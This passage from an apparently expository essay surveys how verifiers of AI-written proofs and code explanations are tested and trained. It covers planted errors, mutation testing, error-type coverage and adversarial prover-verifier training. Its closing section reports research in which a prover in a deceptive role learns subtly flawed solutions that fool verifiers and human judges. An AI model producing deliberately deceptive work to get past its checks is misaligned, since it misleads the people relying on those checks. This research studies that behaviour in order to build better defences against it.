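Kong and colleagues' list has narrower types but omits misquoted literature. Its "citation error" covers only references within the proof. This probably reflects the task more than the provers, because the prompt limited them to well-known theorems, under threat of a zero for using results from research papers. First Proof, by contrast, required research proofs, which normally build on published work. A developer who used the list from the exam problems to test a verifier of research proofs would have had no examples of misquoted papers.

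The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret because the problems changed along with the provers. Of the comparisons here, only Kong and colleagues' used the same problems for a weak and a strong prover, and the stronger prover made the same named types of error in different proportions. The clearest new types of error, misquoted papers and proofs of an unintended reading, appeared where provers could cite research papers or the question was ambiguous. This suggests that a list is more likely to miss errors when provers move to a new kind of problem than when they get better at the old kind, although the unexplained failures under "Other" leave some doubt.

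Verifiers may detect a known type of error at a different rate in research proofs than in exam answers, because research proofs rely on more obscure theorems. Testers therefore need fresh examples of the known types as well as examples of any new ones.

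## Tests with planted errors of known type

It is hard to collect enough natural errors to estimate a detection rate. In Kong and colleagues' comparison of two provers, for instance, theorem misapplication appeared only three times in 271 failed proofs. Testers can instead insert an error of a chosen type into a correct solution and ask the verifier to judge the result. They can produce as many examples of each type as they want, and they know in advance where each error is.

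The division proof could come from such a procedure. The claim "if a and b are real numbers, a is not zero and a² = ab, then a = b" is true, and dividing by a proves it. Deleting "a is not zero" and leaving the proof unchanged produces the faulty proof. The original serves as a control, because a verifier that rejects both versions has not detected the error.

### Errors written by a language model

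Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, applied this design on a large scale. They started from correct solutions in PRM800K and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each one with a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark's 6,216 cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. One of its nine categories contains only correct solutions and tests whether a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer.

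Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 cases may contain a planted change that is not an error or is an error of another type.

The next table shows the eight categories with planted flaws. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the highest overall score of the process reward models (PRMs) tested.

| Planted flaw | Human score | Qwen PRM score | Faulty steps flagged by Qwen PRM | Faulty steps flagged by GPT-4o |
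|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 80.2 | 50.4 | 5.4% | 70.4% |
| Circularity | 81.7 | 58.8 | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| False statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 54.5% | 74.3% |
| Rule that holds only elsewhere | 81.3 | 72.2 | 58.7% | 80.4% |
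| Confident false statement | 86.1 | 78.6 | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| Whole benchmark | 83.8 | 68.2 | 38.7% | 58.2% |

Each score is in effect the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying faulty steps, not a detection rate. Because most steps are correct, a verifier that approved every step would score about 46 on the redundancy cases. The Qwen model's 50.4 is barely better because it flagged only about one redundant step in 19 (fourth column).

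GPT-4o flagged more of the faulty steps overall than the Qwen model did, but it also flagged 17% of the correct ones, compared with 6% for Qwen. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had written the errors itself.

Of the models, an experimental Gemini 2.0 model from Google had the best overall score, 68.8. OpenAI's o1-mini matched it on a sample of 394 cases. The human score of 83.8 comes from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent, who judged 450 cases. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well have closed since.

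A redundant step can still be valid. In one case, the solution converts a million lire into dollars, and GPT-4o's version repeats the division 1.50/1200 = 0.00125 to "confirm" it. The repeated line is true and the answer is right. PRM800K's labellers would have rated such a step 0 (neutral) rather than −1 (negative), so when a process reward model (PRM) approves it, the cause may be a different standard rather than a missed error. These cases therefore don't belong in a test for invalid arguments.

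The circularity cases are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues define circularity as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step, and such a loop could be harmless. But one of their examples is circular in the usual sense. The task is to find the value of x³ − 2x + 1, given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The altered solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes this into the equation, finds no conflict and concludes that the value is 2. This answer is correct, so checking it would not reveal the flaw. If many of the cases are like this one, a detection rate of 22.8% is alarming.

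Some of the step labels are also doubtful. One problem asks for the product of four terms such as 1 + cos(π/8), and the original solution correctly reduces it to a product of squared sines. GPT-4o added a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines, which doesn't help with a product. The benchmark labels eight consecutive steps as faulty, but one only states the sum formula, which is true, and another correctly observes that the detour doesn't help. A verifier would lose marks for approving these two steps. The solution also ends with the remark that "the mistake didn't change the value of x", which a prover unaware of its mistake would be unlikely to write.

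The detection rate for a type of error can also depend on where in a solution the errors occur. Song and colleagues found that several PRMs were better at spotting errors that came later in a solution, whereas general-purpose models prompted as judges were about equally good throughout. In their data, circularity begins on average at step 5 and confident false statements at step 11. Position may therefore explain some of the difference between the Qwen model's detection rates for these two types.

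*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a longer list of 20 error types, grouped by the step's purpose, such as restating the problem, dividing it into parts or combining earlier results. GPT-4o planted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded cases in which the error was missing or of the wrong type, leaving 2,995 flawed solutions. The best PRM, again a Qwen model, scored 68.0.

Here too, the type of error is confounded with its position. ReasonEval-7B, a smaller PRM, scored 50.9 on both types of error in restating the problem and between 68.7 and 78.2 on the four types of error in combining results. Solutions usually restate the problem at the start and combine results at the end, so restatement errors begin at step 1.5 on average and combination errors at step 7.2. Planting the same type of error at several positions would separate the effect of type from that of position,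 at least for errors that can occur anywhere.

### Hidden premises

In the PRMBench results, missing conditions are among the flaws that verifiers catch least often, probably because a solution can omit a condition without containing a false sentence. In the preprint *Theoria*, independent researchers Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) tried to make such gaps visible by changing the format of the argument before anyone judges it.

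In their system, a language model rewrites a solution as a series of states. Each state is a list of what the solution has established so far. Every move to the next state needs a justification, which must be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges, also language models, then check the moves one at a time. If Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ are consecutive states, the move between them passes only if

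changes from Sᵢ₋₁ to Sᵢ ⊆ changes that the justification permits,

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

In the division proof, the first state would contain "a and b are real numbers" and "a² = ab". The next would add "a = b", with division by a as the computation. Under the system's rules, a computation cannot divide by a quantity unless an earlier state has established that it is not zero. No earlier state does, so the judge should reject the move. The judge only has to look for "a is not zero" in a short list, while someone reading the original proof has to think of the case where a is zero unprompted.

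Saldivar and Slivinski use this idea to divide missed errors into two groups. In an exposure failure, the format does not show the error as something a judge could object to. In a judge failure, the format shows it but the judge overlooks it. The total is

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

Suppose that ordinary prose hides 30 of 100 errors and the judge misses a tenth of the other 70. Then 37 errors get through. If a new format hides only 5 and the same judge misses a tenth of the other 95, about 15 get through.

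Saldivar and Slivinski therefore predicted that the format would make hidden premises and fabricated citations easier to catch, since it requires each premise and citation to appear as a separate item for a judge to check. They expected no improvement for arithmetic errors, because a wrong number is equally visible in prose, or for misapplied theorems, because in either format the judge has to work out whether the theorem's conditions hold. They made no prediction about circular reasoning.

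The test used 95 machine-generated proofs, each with one planted error, from 15 fields including algebra, chemistry and economics. It compared the paper's structured judging with holistic judging, in which a model reads the whole proof and gives a single verdict. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by structured judging | Caught by holistic judging | Predicted benefit |
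|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) | Yes |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90.0%) | Yes |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95.0%) | 19 (95.0%) | No |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) | No |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) | None stated |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) | |

Structured judging caught 12 flawed proofs that holistic judging missed, and the reverse happened only once. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 tests. Nearly all of the advantage comes from proofs with hidden premises, while the difference for citation errors is only two proofs.

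The results match the prediction, but they are weak evidence that structured judging does not help with some types of error. Holistic judging missed just one arithmetic error and one misapplied theorem, so structured judging could have caught at most one more of each. Structured judging may help with any type of error that holistic judging often misses. A better test would plant arithmetic errors subtle enough that holistic judging catches only 60% of them.

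It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the format. Besides showing the states before and after each move, the structured method checks one step at a time and uses judges with specialised instructions. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with ParaStepVerifier, dividing solutions into steps was enough to improve three of the four judges.

The test has few examples of each error type. A verifier that catches 72% of circular proofs would have about a 5% chance of catching all nine in this test. To be 95% confident that a detection rate is at least 95%, a tester needs 59 examples and no misses. A list of 20 types would therefore need at least 1,180 planted errors, which is practical with machine-generated proofs but would be a huge task with natural ones. An overall rate such as 94.7% can't replace separate rates for each type, because a prover can concentrate on the type that the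 verifier catches least often.

Saldivar and Slivinski also prove that judges cannot detect some errors in their format. The judges see only the rewritten argument, so they have no grounds to object to an error if every state looks as it should and every change is permitted. In one example, the first state replaces the problem's "at most" with "at least", and every later step could then be correct. A separate judge compares the first state with the problem to catch such misreadings, but Saldivar and Slivinski accept that subtle ones can survive. In their other example, a term gradually changes its meaning over several steps, much as "flies" did in Stock's argument about the eagle.

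These are errors of interpretation. A list could still include them, but that does not help a judge who sees only the rewritten version. Saldivar and Slivinski also acknowledge that they did not test their judges against a prover trained to fool them.

### Mutation testing

Software developers plant errors to find out how good their tests are. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, and its only test checks that it returns 3 when both numbers are 3. A developer changes ">" to "<", so the program returns the smaller number. The test still passes, which shows that the test is too weak. Developers call the altered program a mutant and the technique mutation testing. They produce many mutants automatically, using rules called mutation operators, and measure the share that the tests catch.

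For a verifier, the mutants are altered arguments. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, used such arguments to test VERA, a verifier that checks language models' explanations of security flaws in software. In one example, a program releases a block of memory and later tries to read from it. The model correctly identified the type of flaw but not its location, because an out-of-date comment in the code led it to conclude that an earlier line had already released the memory.

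VERA checks a structured record that the model must fill in, rather than free prose. The record covers the variables, the operations on them, the paths the program can take, the state of memory after each operation and the final verdict. Eight checks look for eight types of error. Ordinary software does most of the checking, while language models handle external assumptions, aliases (two names for the same memory) and part of the check on the verdict.

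Because the records have a fixed structure, a program can plant errors in them precisely. Hu and colleagues wrote 13 mutation operators, each aimed at one check, and produced more than 2,700 mutants. The table gives the range of detection rates across five kinds of security flaw.

| Type of error | Example of a mutation | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated path | Refer to a path that the record never declared | 100% |
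| Wrong state change | Reverse the order of two changes | 100% |
| Inconsistent verdict | Reverse the verdict | 100% |
| Reliance on dead code | Move the evidence into code that never runs | 44–91% |
| Missing step | Drop an operation from the sequence | 59–71% |
| Wrong scope | Add a variable that does not exist | 53–68% |
| External assumption | Insert a claim that the code does not support | 20–100% |
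| Wrong alias | Erase the link between two names for the same memory | 17–100% |

For the last two types, the detection rate depended heavily on which language model did the checking. VERA caught 20% to 47% of the external assumptions with GPT-4.1 and at least 90% with a Mistral model. The figures for missing steps are uncertain, because the overall rate of 91.5% in the paper's text doesn't fit the range in its results table.

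The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works as intended, because the operator that plants the error and the check that looks for it apply the same rule. For example, one operator makes a step refer to an undeclared path, and the corresponding check looks for undeclared paths. The lower scores are more informative because they come from checks that have to compare the record with the code or interpret a claim.

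Some of the language models also had trouble with omissions. When GPT-4.1 ran all eight checks itself, it caught only 10% to 44% of the mutations to the sequence of steps. The Mistral model caught at least 94% of the same mutations, so not all language models have this weakness. Hu and colleagues suggest that fluent writing around a gap helps hide it. That would also explain why holistic judging missed so many hidden premises in Saldivar and Slivinski's test.

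Hu and colleagues also looked for errors outside their list. They had three language models examine 3,000 records and describe any flaws in their own words, without showing them the eight types. The models reported 41,365 flaws under 324 labels. All but 21 of the flaws fitted one of the eight types. Of the exceptions, eleven were formatting mistakes, such as misnumbered steps, and ten were one-off problems, such as a mistake about a lock in one function.

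This is better evidence of coverage than most lists have, but it has weaknesses. Hu and colleagues excluded the ten one-off problems because they held that a type of reasoning error has to recur. This rules out rare types by definition, although the Good–Turing method relies on one-off cases to estimate how much a list misses. Some of the eight types are also broad. "External assumption", for instance, covers anything the models labelled an unsupported claim.

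The most serious weakness is that the models could report only flaws they detected. In the same 3,000 records, GPT-4.1 reported 152 verdicts that conflicted with the reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 reported 2,205. Either GPT-4.1 missed most of these conflicts or many of DeepSeek-V3's reports were false. If models can differ this much on a type of error that is fairly easy to describe, all three may have missed subtler types entirely.

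The structure of the records also makes it easier to write a nearly complete list of error types. A record can contain only certain kinds of claim, so, like a syllogism, it can go wrong in a limited number of ways. VERA's eight types cannot be expected to cover the errors in mathematical proofs, where the prover may introduce new objects and methods at any point.

### From simple errors to complex ones

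Mutation testing would be of limited use if it showed only that tests catch simple faults. Its supporters rely on the coupling hypothesis, which the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed in 1978. It holds that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults in a program will also catch most complex ones. The three also assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs. If something similar were true of arguments, a verifier that caught every simple planted error would probably catch most of the complex errors that nobody had thought to plant.

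For software, the hypothesis is plausible because tests run the program. A test that requires 7 as the larger of 3 and 7 fails whenever the program returns anything else, so it needs no description of the fault. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones is similar, because any invalid step should fail. But a verifier that compares each step with a list of known errors may detect circular reasoning perfectly and still miss a misapplied theorem. Coupling is therefore least likely for verifiers that depend most on their lists.

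Complex errors would also have to leave some trace of the simple errors that make them up. In a program, two faults may cancel out for one input, but they are unlikely to do so for every input, so more tests will usually expose them. A verifier has fewer chances to expose such errors in a proof. For instance, it would have had to check the general formula in the password solution, or try it for another week, to find the two sign mistakes.

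The assumption about competent programmers may be the hardest to carry over. It fits the division proof, which is one condition away from being correct, but not attempts to prove a false claim, because no correct proof of that claim exists for a tester to alter. Wrong proof intent, which covers such attempts, was GPT-5.5-xhigh's most common error in Kong and colleagues' data. A tester can imitate some of these attempts by changing the claim in a correct proof, but the result may not resemble a long argument that goes in the wrong direction from the start.

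A direct test of coupling would give several verifiers both planted and natural errors and check whether those that do best on one kind also do best on the other. Two of the studies include something close to this test, and neither result is encouraging.

Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench, another collection of competition problems. The PRMs' accuracy had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, but chose correctly 74.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest, 65.5, and chose correctly 73.4% of the time. However, all seven accuracies fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, which leaves very little variation for any benchmark to predict. With 13 PRMs and two more sets of problems, the correlation was 0.28.

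Saldivar and Slivinski tried their structured method on 185 expert-level questions with known answers. It accepted 105 proposed answers, of which 91.4% were correct. When two holistic judges each accepted the 105 answers they were most confident about, 92.4% and 93.3% were correct, so the structured method no longer had the clear advantage it showed on planted errors. It also rejected 58 of the 155 correct answers, often because it could not express the reasoning in the required format.

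Both comparisons judge success by the final answer, so they count flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer as a success. This could hide an advantage in catching bad steps. Proofs with errors marked by experts, such as the 888 in Kong and colleagues' verification test, would allow a fairer comparison.

Even strong evidence of coupling among known error types would not test whether the list is complete. If a list has no type for misapplied theorems, a verifier that checks whether each step follows and one that only looks for listed errors could both catch every planted error. The test would not distinguish them, even though only the first can be expected to reject a misapplied theorem.

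A tester can estimate how well a verifier detects unlisted errors by leaving one type out of its instructions or training and then planting errors of that type. But the tester still has to think of the type first, and the types that nobody thinks of may also be the hardest to notice.

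## Training verifiers on listed errors

Planted errors can also serve as training data. The verifier in *Deductive Beam Search* (2024), for instance, learned to rank a correct step above false steps that a program made by changing a number, moving a later step forward, or inserting a step from an unrelated problem.

A developer who trains a verifier this way hopes it will learn something more general than the list. It should at least detect natural errors of the listed types, but it can fail to do even that.

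### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach language models to notice and correct mistakes partway through a solution by planting errors in correct solutions and training the models to recover. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving can drift towards the edge of its lane, because its training included no examples of getting back. Engineers dealt with this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

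Their first task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. They trained models on correct solutions, examined the mistakes those models still made, and wrote a program that plants six kinds of error:

- adding or omitting a carry
- adding a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the result
- adding a random whole number between −100 and 100
- replacing one digit with a random digit
- replacing one digit with another that differs by at most 2
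- replacing two neighbouring digits.

In one example, a planted carry error changes the result of 9,872 + 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252. The next line of the training text is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct step. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

The second task was Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid. Each correct move filled a cell for which only one number was still possible. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as repeating a number within a row, and the other half filled a cell for which more than one number was still possible.

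Wu and colleagues used small versions of three models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Google's gemma-3 (1 billion) and Meta's Llama-3.2 (1 billion). To check how well the list covered natural errors, they collected 100 faulty multiplications for each model, cut each one off just before its first error, and had the program generate 10,000 planted errors at that point. At least one planted error was identical to the natural one in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2, which is stronger evidence of coverage than most error lists have.

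To test whether the trained models recognised errors, they then cut each solution off just after its first error and had the model continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next line acknowledged a mistake. The natural errors came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
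| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The share of errors that a model went on to correct fell least for Qwen2.5 on multiplication, but even there it dropped from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of its failures on that task, Qwen2.5 repeated the wrong step. The training also did little to improve final answers. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, but not at all for gemma-3.

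### Why coverage was not enough

On multiplication, gemma-3 missed 80% of its natural errors. The program failed to reproduce only about 1% of those errors, so gaps in the list cannot explain the result.

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between planted errors and the model's own. The program planted errors at random places, whereas the model's own errors depend on the context and tend to occur where the calculation is hard for it. Suppose one planted error in ten falls at a hard place, and the model recognises 20% of those and 90% of the rest. It would then recognise 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 90% = 83% of all planted errors, but only 20% of its own if they all occur at hard places. These shares are invented, but they match gemma-3's results on multiplication.

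A model might check a step by redoing the calculation and comparing the results. This works for a planted error if the model can do the calculation correctly. But a natural error occurs where the model, or a similar one, has already got the calculation wrong, so a second attempt may well give the same wrong answer. Qwen2.5's tendency to repeat its mistakes is consistent with this explanation.

The Sudoku results fit this explanation less well. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen2.5 was worse at recognizing natural errors in Sudoku than in multiplication. They also tried more elaborate ways of choosing where to plant errors, but these did not improve correction. So the exact cause is still unclear.

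For multiplication, a model that recognised every error the program could plant, in any position, would have recognised at least 95% of the natural errors. This worst-case robustness would have been enough, but training on random examples produced only a high average detection rate.

The experiment is limited evidence about verifiers. The models were tiny, and they corrected solutions like their own rather than judging solutions from another source. A separate verifier may fail on different calculations, and so detect errors that the prover cannot. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so gaps in the list might explain part of the fall on Sudoku. They also did not penalise a model for reporting a nonexistent mistake if its next step was correct, so their recognition rates come without a false-rejection rate.

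More realistic planted errors might narrow the difference. Wu and colleagues tried prompting language models to write them, but the resulting errors were often implausible or accompanied by text identifying them as mistakes.

### Typed labels

Training on error types can still help. PathFinder-PRM, the process reward model from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, checks each step for mathematical and consistency errors before scoring it. It reached 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for a Qwen model of the same size and 68.2 for one about ten times larger.

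Most of PathFinder-PRM's training data came from PRM800K, whose human labels do not include the type of error, so a DeepSeek model labeled the error types for the steps that people had marked as wrong. The researchers discarded the model's labels when it found nothing wrong with one of these steps.

They also trained two simpler versions on the same data, one that predicts a score directly and one that first checks for an error of any kind. Comparing the three versions separates the benefit of naming error types from the benefit of checking for errors first. The table includes ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in model-written solutions that experts have marked. It also includes a search test in which the verifier chooses among possible next steps.

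| Version | PRMBench (planted errors) | ProcessBench (natural errors) | Search: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5% |
| Check for any error, then score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4% |
| Check for two types, then score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3% |

Naming the error types added only 0.4 points on PRMBench, where nearly all of the improvement came from checking for errors first. It added 2.5 points on ProcessBench, which suggests that typed labels can help with natural errors.

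The gain in the search test is less convincing. It is an average over six problem sets, and almost all of it comes from the two smallest, both from American school competitions. The typed version solved two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and four more of the 40 in AMC 2023. Gains and losses across the other four sets nearly cancelled out.

PathFinder-PRM is also a poor test of whether training on narrow types carries over to others, because its two types are very broad. "Math errors" include invalid implications, which cover most of what can go wrong in a proof. Its largest advantage over the Qwen model of the same size was on circularity, where it scored 65.8 and the Qwen model 55.1. But the DeepSeek model's labelling instructions mentioned circular logic, and the version that only predicts a score got 66.4, so the advantage probably came from the data rather than the typed check.

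The source of the training solutions mattered more than the error types. Trained on PRM800K alone, PathFinder-PRM scored 65.2 on ProcessBench. Adding about 50,000 solutions by Mistral-7B, a weaker prover than the one behind PRM800K, raised the score to 69.5. The researchers suggest that the weaker model's solutions exposed the verifier to more common failures. Using 200,000 of these solutions instead of 50,000 lowered the score slightly, to 68.75.

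### Adding errors from real use

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) also changed the source of the errors. Its verifier checks the steps in answers to questions that require facts from several passages, such as which of two films had the director who died earlier. If a step fails, the verifier explains the error and suggests a correction, and the model answering the question tries again.

Kwon and colleagues used a language model to insert four kinds of errors into correct solutions: procedural errors, such as repeated or irrelevant steps; attribution errors, such as claims that the passages do not support; logical errors, which are invalid inferences; and wrong final answers. After training a first verifier on these errors, they looked for recurring failures, such as confusing things with similar names. In one example, a solution places Lake Eden in New York because one passage mentions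 a place there called Eden, although another says the lake is in Alberta.

Kwon and colleagues added 848 hard cases based on such failures to the training data. Average accuracy across five models and three sets of questions rose from 82.7% to 85.6%. The gain ranged from 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B to 6.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that planted errors alone were not enough for their verifier.

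This is indirect evidence for Wu and colleagues' finding. The scores measure final answers after the corrections, so they do not show how many more errors the verifier detected. The comparison also lacks a version with 848 additional planted errors, which might have helped as well.

### Leaving a type out of training

To measure how far training carries over to unlisted errors, a developer could train one verifier on the full list and another on everything except circular reasoning, for example, and test both on circular arguments. If d₀ is the detection rate before training, d₁ the rate after training without the type and d₂ the rate after training on the full list, then

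share of the benefit that carries over = (d₁ − d₀) / (d₂ − d₀).

If the detection rates were 30%, 50% and 90%, for example, a third of the benefit would carry over. The comparison is fair only if the three verifiers have similar false-rejection rates. The developer would then repeat the test for each error type on the list, preferably with natural errors as well as planted ones.

No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on reasoning verifiers. Kwon and colleagues came closest when they removed one error category at a time from their verifier's training. Average accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.5 points without procedural errors, 1.8 to 2.6 without attribution errors, and 0.7 to 1.3 without logical errors. The verifier trained on all categories had improved the three models in this test by 8.4, 18.8 and 5.7 points over using no verifier, so most of the benefit remained when any one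 category was removed.

The verifier may still have caught errors from the missing category, or it may have missed them and they did little harm. Procedural errors made up 64.1% of the errors that the full verifier reported, but a repeated or irrelevant step often leaves the answer unchanged. Detection rates for the missing category would distinguish these two explanations, but Kwon and colleagues scored only the final answers.

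Wu and colleagues mention, however, that the models did not learn to correct errors when they planted only invalid moves in the Sudoku solutions. The models also needed examples of the second type, moves that filled a cell that had several candidates. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the models failed only on the missing type.

In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) tested a verifier on new proof lengths rather than new error types. They trained a model to label each statement in logic puzzles about invented categories as true or false. They planted every error by negating a statement, so that "every impus is temperate" might become "every impus is not temperate". After training on proofs with four deductions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labelled about 96% of statements correctly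 in proofs with three or five, compared with about 66% for the same model with only a prompt. Kim and colleagues warn that the search method they used to produce training labels can be sensitive to the distribution of errors, and they describe their results on natural errors as preliminary.

*VeriBound* (2026) derives an upper limit on a verifier's error on unseen tasks, which depends partly on how much those tasks differ from the training tasks. It also discusses FOVER, an earlier method in which process reward models trained on formal logic and theorem proving became better at checking ordinary mathematics and everyday reasoning. However, a new task can contain familiar errors. A verifier might learn to recognise circular reasoning in formal logic and then catch it in a word problem, without getting better at catching misapplied theorems.

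### Unforeseen changes to images

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers against one way of altering images, such as small changes to every pixel, and tested them on others. Their six unforeseen attacks included warping the image, adding artificial fog or snow, and altering its compressed JPEG form. The equivalent experiment is missing for reasoning.

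Each attack score in the next table compares a classifier with classifiers trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as the best of them. The first column gives the largest change the attacker could make to each pixel during training, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
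|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some of the protection carried over, since even moderate training tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. But when Kang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 to 16, the score rose on the familiar attack and fell on the unforeseen ones. A tester who used only the familiar attack would have concluded that the classifier was becoming more robust. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more attacks did not easily solve the problem.

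The same could happen to a verifier. Longer training on ten listed error types might raise its detection rate for all ten while lowering it for an unlisted type, and a test based on the list would show only the improvement.

### What the theory requires

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) worked out a condition under which training against one set of attacks also protects against a larger set. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T the larger set available to the attacker. For a classifier f, let L_S(f) be the average loss (higher is worse) when the attacker picks the worst change in S for each image, and let L_T(f) be the same for T. If every change in T were also in S, L_T(f) could not exceed L_S(f), so training against S would be enough. Because T is larger, Dai and colleagues needed a limit on the difference between the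 two losses.

They divided the classifier into two parts. The first, h, turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the second turns the features into a label. The variation V(h, T) measures how far an attacker can move the features. For each image, it takes the largest distance between the features of any two versions allowed by T, and then averages this over all images. Their theorem implies that

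L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσV(h, T),

where σ limits how quickly the second part's output can change as the features change, and ρ does the same for the loss as the output changes. The idea is that an attacker who can barely move the features can barely raise the loss.

Suppose the loss under S is 0.1 and ρσ is 0.5. If the variation is 0.2, the loss under T is at most 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the variation is 4, the limit is 2.1, which may be too high to be useful.

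The developer cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore need a second condition, a function that links variation across S to variation across T, so that reducing the first also limits the second. In their tests on several image datasets, adding a penalty for variation across S during training improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. But the link is an assumption about the unknown attacks that training data from S alone cannot confirm.

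Applying this to verifiers takes some care, because planting an error in a proof changes the right verdict from "accept" to "reject", while changing an image leaves the right label the same. A verifier's features should therefore differ between a correct proof and a faulty one, but stay similar across different faulty versions of a proof, whether the fault is a wrong sum, a circular argument or a misapplied theorem. Features that recorded whether each step follows from the earlier ones would have this property.

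The second condition would then require that a verifier which treats all listed errors alike also treats unlisted errors the same way. Nobody appears to have shown that this holds for reasoning errors. The condition would fail for a verifier that had only learned a warning sign for each listed type, because its features could be almost identical for all the listed errors and still differ for an unlisted one.

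## Experiments in which the prover chooses its own errors

A tester still has to think of a type of error before leaving it out of a verifier's training. Some researchers avoid this by training a prover to look for errors that the verifier misses.

In the basic design, the prover gets no list of errors. It earns a reward whenever it writes something wrong that the verifier accepts. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the prover's output, train the prover against the new verifier, and repeat. If the prover finds a weakness that nobody has named, the verifier still gets examples of it.

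The verifier's verdict doesn't show whether the work it accepted was wrong, so the reward needs a separate test of correctness. The choice of test is important because the prover can learn only the errors that the test detects.

### Deceptive provers on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family in this way on school word problems, to get solutions that people and weaker models could easily check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). Their threat model describes an attacker instead of a set of errors. Ideally, the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any model of the prover's family could write.

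The prompt assigned a single prover either a helpful or a deceptive role. In both roles, the prover was rewarded for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but these had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the deceptive role. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known answer. Each round began with a new verifier, trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.

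In the early rounds, the deceptive solutions often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that did not follow. Later solutions were mostly sound, with a subtler flaw. In one, the prover translated the problem into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the solutions, the worst portion of each still scored very low in the later rounds, but the average score rose. Human contractors working under a time limit also became less accurate at judging the deceptive solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

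Their main analysis tracks how subtle the flaws became but does not sort them into types, so it does not show whether the prover found any error missing from an ordinary list. The wrong equation, at least, would probably count as a problem misinterpretation on Kong and colleagues' list.

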